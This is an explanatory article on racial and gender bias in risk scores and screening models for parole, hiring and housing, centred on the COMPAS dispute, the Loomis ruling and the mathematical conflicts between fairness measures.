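# Racial and gender bias in machine-learning systems used for parole, hiring and housing

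## How does a model trained on past records come to treat groups differently?

Courts, employers and landlords use statistical models to help decide who leaves prison, who gets a job interview and who gets a home. Most of these models are built by machine learning, in which a computer uses past records, called training data, to derive a rule that links facts about a person to a label. The label is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict, such as a new arrest or a past hire. A model has racial or gender bias if its rule produces systematically different results for different groups. This can happen even if nobody enters race or gender and nobody intends the result. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), an early and influential paper, disputed the claim by advocates of data mining that it takes human prejudice out of decisions. It pointed out that imperfect data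 let an algorithm "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", and that some of the useful patterns a computer finds are just older patterns of exclusion.

### Where the models enter, and what kinds there are

In criminal justice, models usually produce a risk score, a number or category that ranks people by their predicted chance of a bad outcome. Judges see these scores when they decide on release before trial, and parole boards see them when they decide on release from prison. In hiring, models choose who sees a job advertisement, search databases for candidates, score video interviews and sort applications. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite a report that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use algorithms or AI to support hiring, a figure that presumably includes tools as simple as keyword filters. In housing, landlords buy screening scores for prospective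 tenants, lenders use models to approve mortgages, and advertising platforms use them to decide who sees a listing.

The simplest model is a points-based score, in which someone chooses a few inputs and a fixed weight for each. Doctors use the body mass index this way if they divide a patient's weight by height squared and flag anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use this example in their textbook chapter *Classification*, and note that the index runs too high for tall people. So a formula can be systematically wrong for one group even if it wasn't built from training data.

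A classifier learns its weights from examples. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, trained one on the files of eight American IT firms. The inputs were the résumé and details of the job, and the label was whether the applicant got a callback. Such a classifier typically produces a probability, which a cut-off turns into a yes or no.

A ranking system puts people in order and shows the top of the list, with no fixed cut-off. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a model compares the text of a job posting with each of more than 180,000 CVs, computes a match score and recommends the highest scorers to a recruiter. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and an employer can then give it a résumé and ask for a rating. Past hiring decisions don't have to serve as labels, so it is harder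 to trace where a preference came from.

### Five routes

Researchers classify the causes of bias in different ways. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists six, while *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats four as basic. In parole, hiring and housing, five causes cover most cases, and one system can have several of them at once.

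The labels a model learns to predict can reflect unequal treatment. Nobody has a complete list of crimes, so developers train release scores on arrests. If police search for drugs in one neighbourhood but not another, the same conduct leaves a record only in the first. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, above all for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. Some criminologists have argued that arrests for violent crime are nearly free of racial bias, but according to the paper, the evidence they cite does not show that offenders of different races are equally likely to be arrested for the same offence.

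How much this affects actual scores is hard to measure, because unobserved crimes can only be estimated. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Butcher and colleagues (2023) estimated the number of unobserved offences for each demographic group and added them to real arrest records. On four risk tools in current use, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people with a similar arrest record, but 4.5 to 11.0 points higher than white people with a similar estimated record of offending. The second range depends on an estimate that nobody can check directly, so its direction is more reliable than its size. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found that the racial skew in a much-studied dataset on COMPAS, a commercial risk score, resembles the skew that earlier researchers had measured in arrests. The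 paper describes this as strong but not conclusive evidence that the skew in arrests is the cause.

Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with records held back from training. This test will not catch bad labels, because the held-back records were labeled the same way. Models trained on tainted examples therefore appear to perform well, as Barocas (2019) observed in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*.

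A model can also treat groups differently because its training data comes mostly from one group. If a firm's past engineers were nearly all men, its records contain few examples of successful careers among women, so the model's predictions about women are less reliable. Suresh and Guttag add that representative sampling does not solve this, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the population will make up about 5 percent of the sample, which may still be too few people to learn from.

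Collecting more records can reduce some biases but not others, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and it improves when she adds many more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model trained on human ratings of job candidates that marks women down. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model doesn't improve because the problem is in the ratings, and the new ones came from the same source.

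A third way is through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about race or gender even when the model is given neither. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A single proxy is often weak, but a model can combine many of them. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female. That correlation is far too small to identify anyone's gender, but a whole browsing history of such correlations can be enough. Deleting the gender column therefore often achieves little, because if gender helped to predict the label, training will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining data.

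Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well classifiers could tell men's résumés from women's as signs of gender were removed. They trained the classifiers on 174,000 men's résumés paired with 174,000 women's of similar experience, degree and skills. The score is the chance that a classifier correctly identifies which is the woman's when given one man's and one woman's résumé drawn at random, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.85 before anything was removed, 0.78 without names and other identifiers, and 0.75 without gendered words such as "waitress". Removing hobbies as well made no visible difference. A stronger classifier scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. The score came near guessing, at 0.54, only after the researchers deleted the 40,000 terms most indicative of gender, and the model that predicted callbacks had begun to lose accuracy long before that. Even the 0.54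 may understate how much gender information was left, because they did not retrain the gender classifier on the stripped text, so it could not learn new cues.

Newer studies broadly agree that language models can infer group membership from anonymised résumés, though how well depends on the trait. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore. They found that a language model could infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant listed, while hobbies and activities helped it infer gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied German résumés written by language models and found that, after anonymisation, gender was still strongly recoverable from gender-neutral words, but ethnicity only weakly so. These findings alone are not evidence of bias in selection. Parasurama and Sedoc treat two conditions as necessary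 for such bias: the model must be able to tell the groups apart, and doing so must help it predict the past decisions.

Bias from missing inputs is harder to notice. A tenant-screening model that records an eviction case but not its outcome will treat a tenant who won in court like one who lost. If landlords bring more baseless cases against one group, that group's scores will suffer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls this omitted variable bias. Unlike bias from a proxy, it comes from information the model lacks, so deleting more columns can make it worse.

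Finally, the goal a model is given can lead it to treat groups differently. A platform that earns money from clicks may show an advertisement for truck drivers mainly to men because men have clicked on such advertisements a little more often, even though the employer asked to reach everyone. Jobindex does not know which candidates get hired, so it trained its ranking on whether the people its recruiters contacted reacted well or badly to the suggested job. About 71 percent of them never answered. If men and women differ in whether or how they reply, that difference could affect the ranking even if it has nothing to do with ability.

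### An invented hiring model

Suppose a company has records of 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally qualified. Its managers preferred men and hired 400 of them, against 200 women. They paid no attention to hobbies. But 800 of the men and only 200 of the women listed football on their résumés, and the résumés otherwise hold nothing of use. The records then look like this:

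| | Men | Women | Total | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football: applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | |
| Football: hired | 320 | 40 | 360 | 36% |
| No football: applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | |
| No football: hired | 80 | 160 | 240 | 24% |

The company deletes gender from its records and trains a model on them to predict who gets hired. The model gives footballers higher scores because 36 percent of them were hired, against 24 percent of other applicants. That gap exists only because most footballers were men, and men were hired more often. The next year, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women play football, as before. The company interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores, so it interviews 80 men and 20 women, all of them footballers.

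The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here it is 20/100 divided by 80/100, or 0.25. The managers' ratio was 0.5 (20 percent over 40 percent), so the model disadvantages women more than the managers whose decisions it was trained on. This happens because the company takes only the top of the list, which turns a 12-point gap in predicted chances into the difference between selection and rejection.

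### Kinds of error, and calibration

Selection rates do not measure whether the predictions were right. Checking that requires knowing the outcomes. If a hypothetical risk score is applied to 1,000 people on release and police later rearrest 400 of them, the base rate, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 40 percent.

| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) |
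| Rated low risk | 160 (false negatives) | 540 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged (60 of 600, or 10 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were rated low risk (160 of 400, or 40 percent). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest (240 of 300, or 80 percent). A researcher who suspects bias calculates these figures separately for each group and compares them. "Positive" means that the model predicted the outcome, whether good or bad. In release decisions, a false positive may keep someone in prison, but in hiring it gets an unsuitable applicant an interview, and a false negative denies a suitable applicant that chance. *Classification* identifies this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

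In disputes about race and gender, calibration means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whatever their group. If 60 percent of white people with a score of 7 are arrested again, so are 60 percent of Black people with a 7. Ordinary training often produces this property if the inputs include group membership or allow a good guess at it. In *Classification*, a standard model that predicts income from census data for California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both genders.

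Calibration only measures how well scores match the label, though, so a calibrated model can still favour one group as past decisions did. The football company's model is not calibrated by gender, because it scores all footballers at 36 percent, while managers hired 40 percent of the men among them and 20 percent of the women. Adding gender back would fix the calibration, but every man would then score 40 percent and every woman 20 percent, and all 100 interviews would go to men.

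### Three claims that need separate evidence

A ratio of 0.25 shows that a disparity exists, but showing that the model caused it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. In the invented company, the managers' ratio was already 0.5, so the model accounts for the worsening but not the whole gap. Real comparisons are seldom this clear. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, where recruiters consulted the model's list for some jobs and skipped it for others. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed, so differences between the two sets may partly reflect the jobs.

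Statistics cannot show whether a disparity is unjust. Suresh and Guttag give an example where nothing is wrong with the data. In 2018, women were 5 percent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5 percent women would be accurate, but it could reinforce the stereotype that chief executives are men.

American employment law recognizes two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification, and it doesn't require proof of intent. An article in the National Law Review warns against treating the statistical comparison of outcomes, which only measures a gap, as a third kind of discrimination. The two doctrines can also conflict. According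 to Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, a designer must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines were still on the books of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, as of EEOC (2024). A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a handful of applicants. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can still defend it by validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that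 the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

These guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared their approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. The department says a claimant must show that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and name an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity. In its view, the employer need only show that the practice is reasonable, is useful or helps a valid business purpose. The National Law Review reported that the commission's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

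## Were the COMPAS risk scores biased against Black defendants and women?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the most argued-over risk score. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Staff fill in a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. Race is not an input, though some of the answers may be proxies for it.

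The questionnaire has 137 items, but most have no effect on the risk scores. The great majority record needs, such as help with housing or drug use, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical 2018 journal article. The company's guide, cited by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), says the risk scores depend largely on criminal history and make limited use of things that can change, such as criminal associates. A person who has never committed a violent offence can still score medium or high for violence. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision. The company treats the weights as a trade secret, so outsiders can compare scores with outcomes but cannot inspect the formula.

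COMPAS produces separate scores for the risk of each outcome, including any new offence and a new violent offence. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and its developer labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The score ranks a person's risk against a comparison group and is not a percentage chance of reoffending.

Several states still use COMPAS. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012, and an undated table from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs lists it as Michigan's parole tool. LAist reported in 2026 that a California state report names it among six high-risk automated systems now in use. California's corrections department uses it to predict reoffending. The evidence for New York is weaker. Concourse's *Dept. of Corrections & Community Supervision* (2026), a third-party dashboard, lists a Northpointe recidivism score that the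 department uses to classify prisoners and assign them to programmes. The same page shows no completed bias testing for any of the department's four AI systems.

### What ProPublica measured

The best-known evidence on race concerns pretrial detention, not parole. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold people in jail before trial. *Machine Bias* described software used across the country to predict future criminals as "biased against blacks". The same four reporters set out their method separately.

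*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) draws on scores that the reporters obtained from the county sheriff through a public records request. The scores covered all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters discarded scores made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

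Next they needed a label. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested the person for a new crime within two years of the score. Traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The two-year window came from Northpointe's guide. So, in effect, did the cut-off: the guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, so the reporters grouped medium with high and compared both with low. They meant to leave out anyone they had followed for less than two years, and ended up with 7,214 defendants. The results for Black and white defendants were these:

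| | Rated low | Rated medium or high |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants, the rate was 23 percent. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest who had been rated low, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. But positive predictive value, the share of defendants with a medium or high score who had a new arrest, was similar, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

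The gap in false positive rates remained when Larson and colleagues excluded medium scores and counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so the ratio grew from about two to about three. The violence score had a similar gap (38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants) and was a much poorer predictor. Only a fifth of the people it rated medium or high were arrested for a violent crime within the next two years.

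Raw error rates don't show whether the groups differed in ways that would justify different scores, so the reporters fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a medium or high score from several facts at once. It covered 6,172 people and controlled for age, gender, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person was later arrested again. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and 77 percent more likely on the violence score.

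The 45 percent figure does not hold for everyone. The published coefficients give roughly that difference for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, whose chance of a higher score is about 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. For the same man with ten prior offences, the chances are about 76 and 84 percent, a relative difference of only 10 percent. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* says the test "isolated the effect of race", which is too strong, because the model counted prior offences but left out other things that can raise a COMPAS score, such as past failures on supervision. The regression shows that a handful of controls cannot explain the gap, but it can't show that the formula adds points for being Black or for a proxy of it.

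### The replies

Northpointe disputed the analysis in a letter to ProPublica before publication. Afterwards it analysed the data itself, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe argued that a fair score should be about equally accurate for Black and white defendants and should mean about the same thing for both. By that standard, COMPAS does quite well in ProPublica's own table. Among people rated medium or high risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest. Among those rated low risk, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were rearrested. If anything, the ratings slightly understated the rearrest rate of Black defendants compared with white defendants.

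A sharper reply came in September 2016 from three criminal justice researchers, one of whom worked for the federal courts' administrative office. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression data. They asked how often a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. The answer was 69 percent of the time for white defendants and 70 percent for Black defendants, where 50 would be guessing. They also compared outcomes at each level of the score:

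| COMPAS level | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues found that once their model included the score, adding the defendant's race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. This is the standard test for bias in educational and psychological testing, and they faulted the reporters for ignoring it. Under this test, a difference in average scores is not bias if it corresponds to a difference in outcomes.

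The rejoinder is also right that ProPublica made too much of one result, a difference by race in how strongly the score predicted a new arrest. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance despite a sample of more than 10,000. The rejoinder also objects that Northpointe developed these scales for people on probation or parole, so testing them on people awaiting trial was unfair to the tool. This is a good reason not to apply the Broward results to parole, but not a good reason to dismiss them, since Broward did score people before trial. The objection also applies equally to the rejoinder's own favourable results, which come from the same defendants.

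Flores and colleagues argued that COMPAS has three levels, that nobody should force it into a yes or no, and that anyone who does should try both possible cut-offs. This objection is weaker than they suggest. ProPublica had tried both cut-offs. Flores and colleagues found lower false positive rates when only high scores counted, but the rate for Black defendants (14 percent) was still nearly three times the rate for white defendants (5 percent). Their tables therefore reproduce the disparity that ProPublica reported, although they rejected calling it bias.

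The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers. Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, yet a medium or high score indicated roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. Both findings can be true because 51 percent of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data had a new arrest, against 39 percent of the white ones. Researchers soon proved that when these base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general equalise both measures.

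Both sides also counted a new arrest as reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* suggests that arrests in the COMPAS data are racially skewed. If so, a score that matches rearrest rates equally well for both groups would still exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, and the rejoinder's test could not detect it. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that the justice system might be biased against poor minorities, including through policing, but argued that risk scores could still improve on the status quo. The Broward data cannot settle that claim, because it depends on what judges do without scores.

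### An error in the data

ProPublica published its dataset, which became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. For three years, none of the many researchers who used it, including those at Northpointe, pointed out a mistake in how the reporters had assembled it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the mistake by plotting the dates when the county scored people.

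The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so a two-year follow-up was possible only for people scored by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied that limit to people with no new arrest but not to recidivists. Someone scored in October 2014 whom police arrested again in 2015 stayed in the data, while someone scored on the same day who had no new arrest dropped out. This left 998 recidivists too many. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent. Barenstein recalculated the figures by race:

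| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Rated low and had no new arrest, as a share of all rated low | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate could have changed, but it barely does because the recidivists removed had much the same scores as those who remain. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds.

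The correction does more to weaken claims about how well COMPAS predicts. Of everyone with a medium or high score, 48 percent had no new arrest within two years, not 39 percent as the published data implied. Among white defendants with those scores, just over half had no new arrest. The rearrest rates that Flores and colleagues gave for each level are too high for the same reason. The gap in positive predictive value also widens from four points to six, so the makers' claim that a rating means the same for both races is somewhat less exact than it looked. White defendants with a medium or high score were still less likely than Black defendants with those scores to have a new arrest, so on this measure the score was slightly harsher on white defendants.

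### Women

The results for women are nearly the reverse of those for race. Larson and colleagues estimated that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. These estimates come from a survival analysis, which accounts for people followed for less than the full period, so the error that Barenstein found should not affect them. The reporters gave this difference one short paragraph and warned that officials reading the scores might overlook it.

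*Fairness by Gender*, a teaching case study by Allen Downey in Elements of Data Science, repeated ProPublica's tables by sex, again grouping medium scores with high. The false positive rate was 32 percent for both sexes, and the false negative rate was 37 percent for men and 39 percent for women. COMPAS therefore treated women fairly by the error-rate test it had failed for Black defendants. But positive predictive value, the share of people rated medium or high risk who were charged again, was 64 percent for men and only 51 percent for women. Women scored one to two points higher than men with the same actual rate of new charges. Downey used the uncorrected file, so the true rates of new charges are lower for both sexes.

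Anyone who thinks COMPAS was fair to Black defendants because a given score meant the same for both races should conclude that it was unfair to women. Someone who sees bias in unequal error rates should conclude that it was biased against Black defendants but not against women. I know of no single standard by which the Broward scores were fair with respect to both race and gender.

Making the score mean the same thing for men and women also has a drawback, because their error rates would differ. Downey calculated that the county would have to flag men from a score of about 3.4 and women only from about 6.8. The false positive rate would then be 39 percent for men and 9 percent for women. Among people who later faced a new charge, 74 percent of women and 31 percent of men would not have been flagged.

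In ProPublica's regression, women were also 19 percent more likely than men to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, with prior offences, age and later arrests held constant. This over-scoring did not extend to the violence score, on which women were less likely than comparable men to get a higher rating.

Leaving gender out of a model can produce this result without any prejudice in the data. Suppose 400 men and 100 women have identical records, and 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women are later arrested again. A model without gender gives everyone the combined rate of 46 percent (230 of 500), which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The error is larger for women because most of the people in the data are men, as were 81 percent of the defendants in Broward County.

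In *Comparing meters to yards*, Hamilton tested ways of building a different risk assessment, for young people, using records of 241,596 of them from ten states. Here too, gender-neutral scoring was likely to put girls in risk categories that were too high, and giving girls more weight in the data had similar problems. Scoring girls and boys separately corrected this. Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

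### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided

Eric Loomis, a man sentenced in Wisconsin, argued that the use of COMPAS scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the scores took gender into account. Since men reoffend more often than women, counting gender would tend to raise a man's score. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His scores were high on all three scales in his COMPAS report. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and his record, in ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

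The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both men and women, so using gender serves accuracy and not a discriminatory purpose. It also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on gender. Loomis had cited a US Supreme Court decision that struck down different drinking ages for men and women even though the state had statistics to support them. That case concerned equal protection, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether using an accurate generalisation about gender would violate equal protection.

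The court also did not know how COMPAS used gender, because the formula was secret and the parties disagreed. Loomis believed that the software counted being male as a risk factor. The State replied that men and women took the same assessment and that the software then ranked each person against others of the same gender. If the State was right, a woman's score of 8 would indicate a lower risk than a man's 8, because she was ranked against other women, who reoffend less as a group. Ranking within each gender could therefore produce the pattern found in Broward County, and using gender would not by itself make the scores more accurate for women.

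On race, the court cited ProPublica's analysis, then less than two months old, and noted that Northpointe disputed it. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

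Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that Northpointe's tool was not developed for sentencing. The warning also states that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, a caution the court expected to change as new research came in. On race, it states that some studies "have raised questions" about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk. It does not give the size of the racial gap or explain that the gap was in the error rates and not in what a given score meant. The required warnings do not mention women.

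## Why can one risk score pass one fairness test and fail another?

In Broward County, COMPAS had nearly equal predictive value for Black and white defendants, but its error rates for the two groups differed widely. A better formula could not have fixed this completely. Two papers proved that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no score can give two groups the same positive predictive value and also the same false positive and false negative rates.

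### The arithmetic

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the proof for yes-or-no ratings, which needs only the two-by-two table of ratings and outcomes. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not.

1. The true positives number pN × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate.
2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value.
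3. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by (1 − p)N.

Combining the three steps cancels N and leaves:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The tables that Larson and colleagues published for ProPublica supply every number needed to check this, again counting medium and high scores as flagged:

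| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR (product of the last three) | 44.8% | 23.5% |

These are the false positive rates that ProPublica reported. If both groups had the PPV and FNR of all defendants combined, 61.4 and 37.4 percent, only p/(1 − p) would still differ, and the false positive rate would be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The gap would shrink from 21 points to 16, so the base rates account for most of it but not all. Barenstein's correction of the data lowers both base rates but doesn't narrow the 16-point gap. The same calculation on the corrected figures gives 43 and 25 percent.

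The score cannot have equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV for both groups at once, and Chouldechova calculated what would happen if one of them differed. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one while keeping PPV equal would raise the Black false negative rate from 28 percent to around 70 percent. The county could instead equalise both error rates, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, and let PPV differ. If both groups had the error rates found for all defendants together, a medium or high rating would mean a 67 percent chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 56 percent for a white one. Chouldechova thought this might be the best option in at least some cases.

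Fairness tests can also conflict when scores, such as COMPAS's scores from 1 to 10, are used without a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They asked for calibration and two kinds of balance: people with a new arrest should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without one.

A short argument shows why calibration and balance conflict. If scores are expressed as probabilities, calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. So p = px + (1 − p)y, where x is the average score of people in the group who have a new arrest and y is the average score of those who don't. This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Balance makes y/(1 − x) the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) differs if their base rates do. Both conditions can then hold only if prediction is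 perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, this doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

### How much room is left

The theorems rule out satisfying both calibration and balance exactly, but an agency might accept small violations. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives a minimum for the combined violations, suitably weighted, by multiplying the difference in base rates by the average distance between a score and the outcome, where a new arrest counts as 1 and no arrest as 0. With base rates 12 points apart and an average distance of 0.4, the minimum is about 0.05. This figure is not directly comparable to a 21-point gap in false positive rates because it concerns average scores, and a cut-off can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in who gets flagged.

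More accurate prediction can also reduce the conflict between fairness tests. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They proved that the weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance between two groups equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. In Broward County, Black defendants made up 66 percent of the Black and white defendants with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without. Adjusting the score can't change those shares, but halving the squared error would halve the total. In their experiments, many fairness fixes mostly replaced one violation with another, and fixes that made predictions less accurate tended to increase the total. Violations in opposite directions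 cancel in this sum, so the total can be small even when individual violations are large. Predicting new arrests accurately is also difficult, and COMPAS is right only about 65 percent of the time.

Other researchers change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who calibrate the score but equalise error rates only in the yes-or-no decisions based on it. They also worked out when this is possible. Chouldechova's formula still applies to those decisions, so rearrest rates among flagged people will differ between groups. The same review covers Jung and colleagues' finding that, when people respond to the rule in choosing whether to offend, the rule that minimises crime also equalises error rates, provided that the evidence about individuals follows the same pattern in every group. That is a strong assumption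 where police watch some groups more closely than others.

### Which measure should count?

The argument for equal error rates is about the people the score gets wrong. Similar rearrest rates among flagged defendants of both races don't help a Black defendant who is flagged but would not be rearrested. If a flag meant jail and a low rating meant release, Black defendants with no new arrest would be jailed 1.9 times as often as their white counterparts. Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

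A judge, however, cannot know who will commit a crime and has only an estimate of risk. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) therefore argue that one cut-off should apply to everyone. Detention does harm and preventing a violent crime brings a benefit, so a court should detain people whose risk exceeds the harm divided by the benefit. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the cut-off is 50 percent. The defendant's race is not part of this calculation. Equal false positive rates would generally require a different cut-off for each race, so the court would release some Black defendants while detaining white defendants who pose less risk.

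They estimated the effects of equalizing false positive rates with data on 3,377 Broward defendants. They trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, and assumed that the county would detain 30 percent of defendants. Under equal false positive rates, 14 percent of the detainees would be people whom a single cut-off would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7 percent. They also report that the single cut-off would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32 percent of those who were Black and 14 percent of those who were white.

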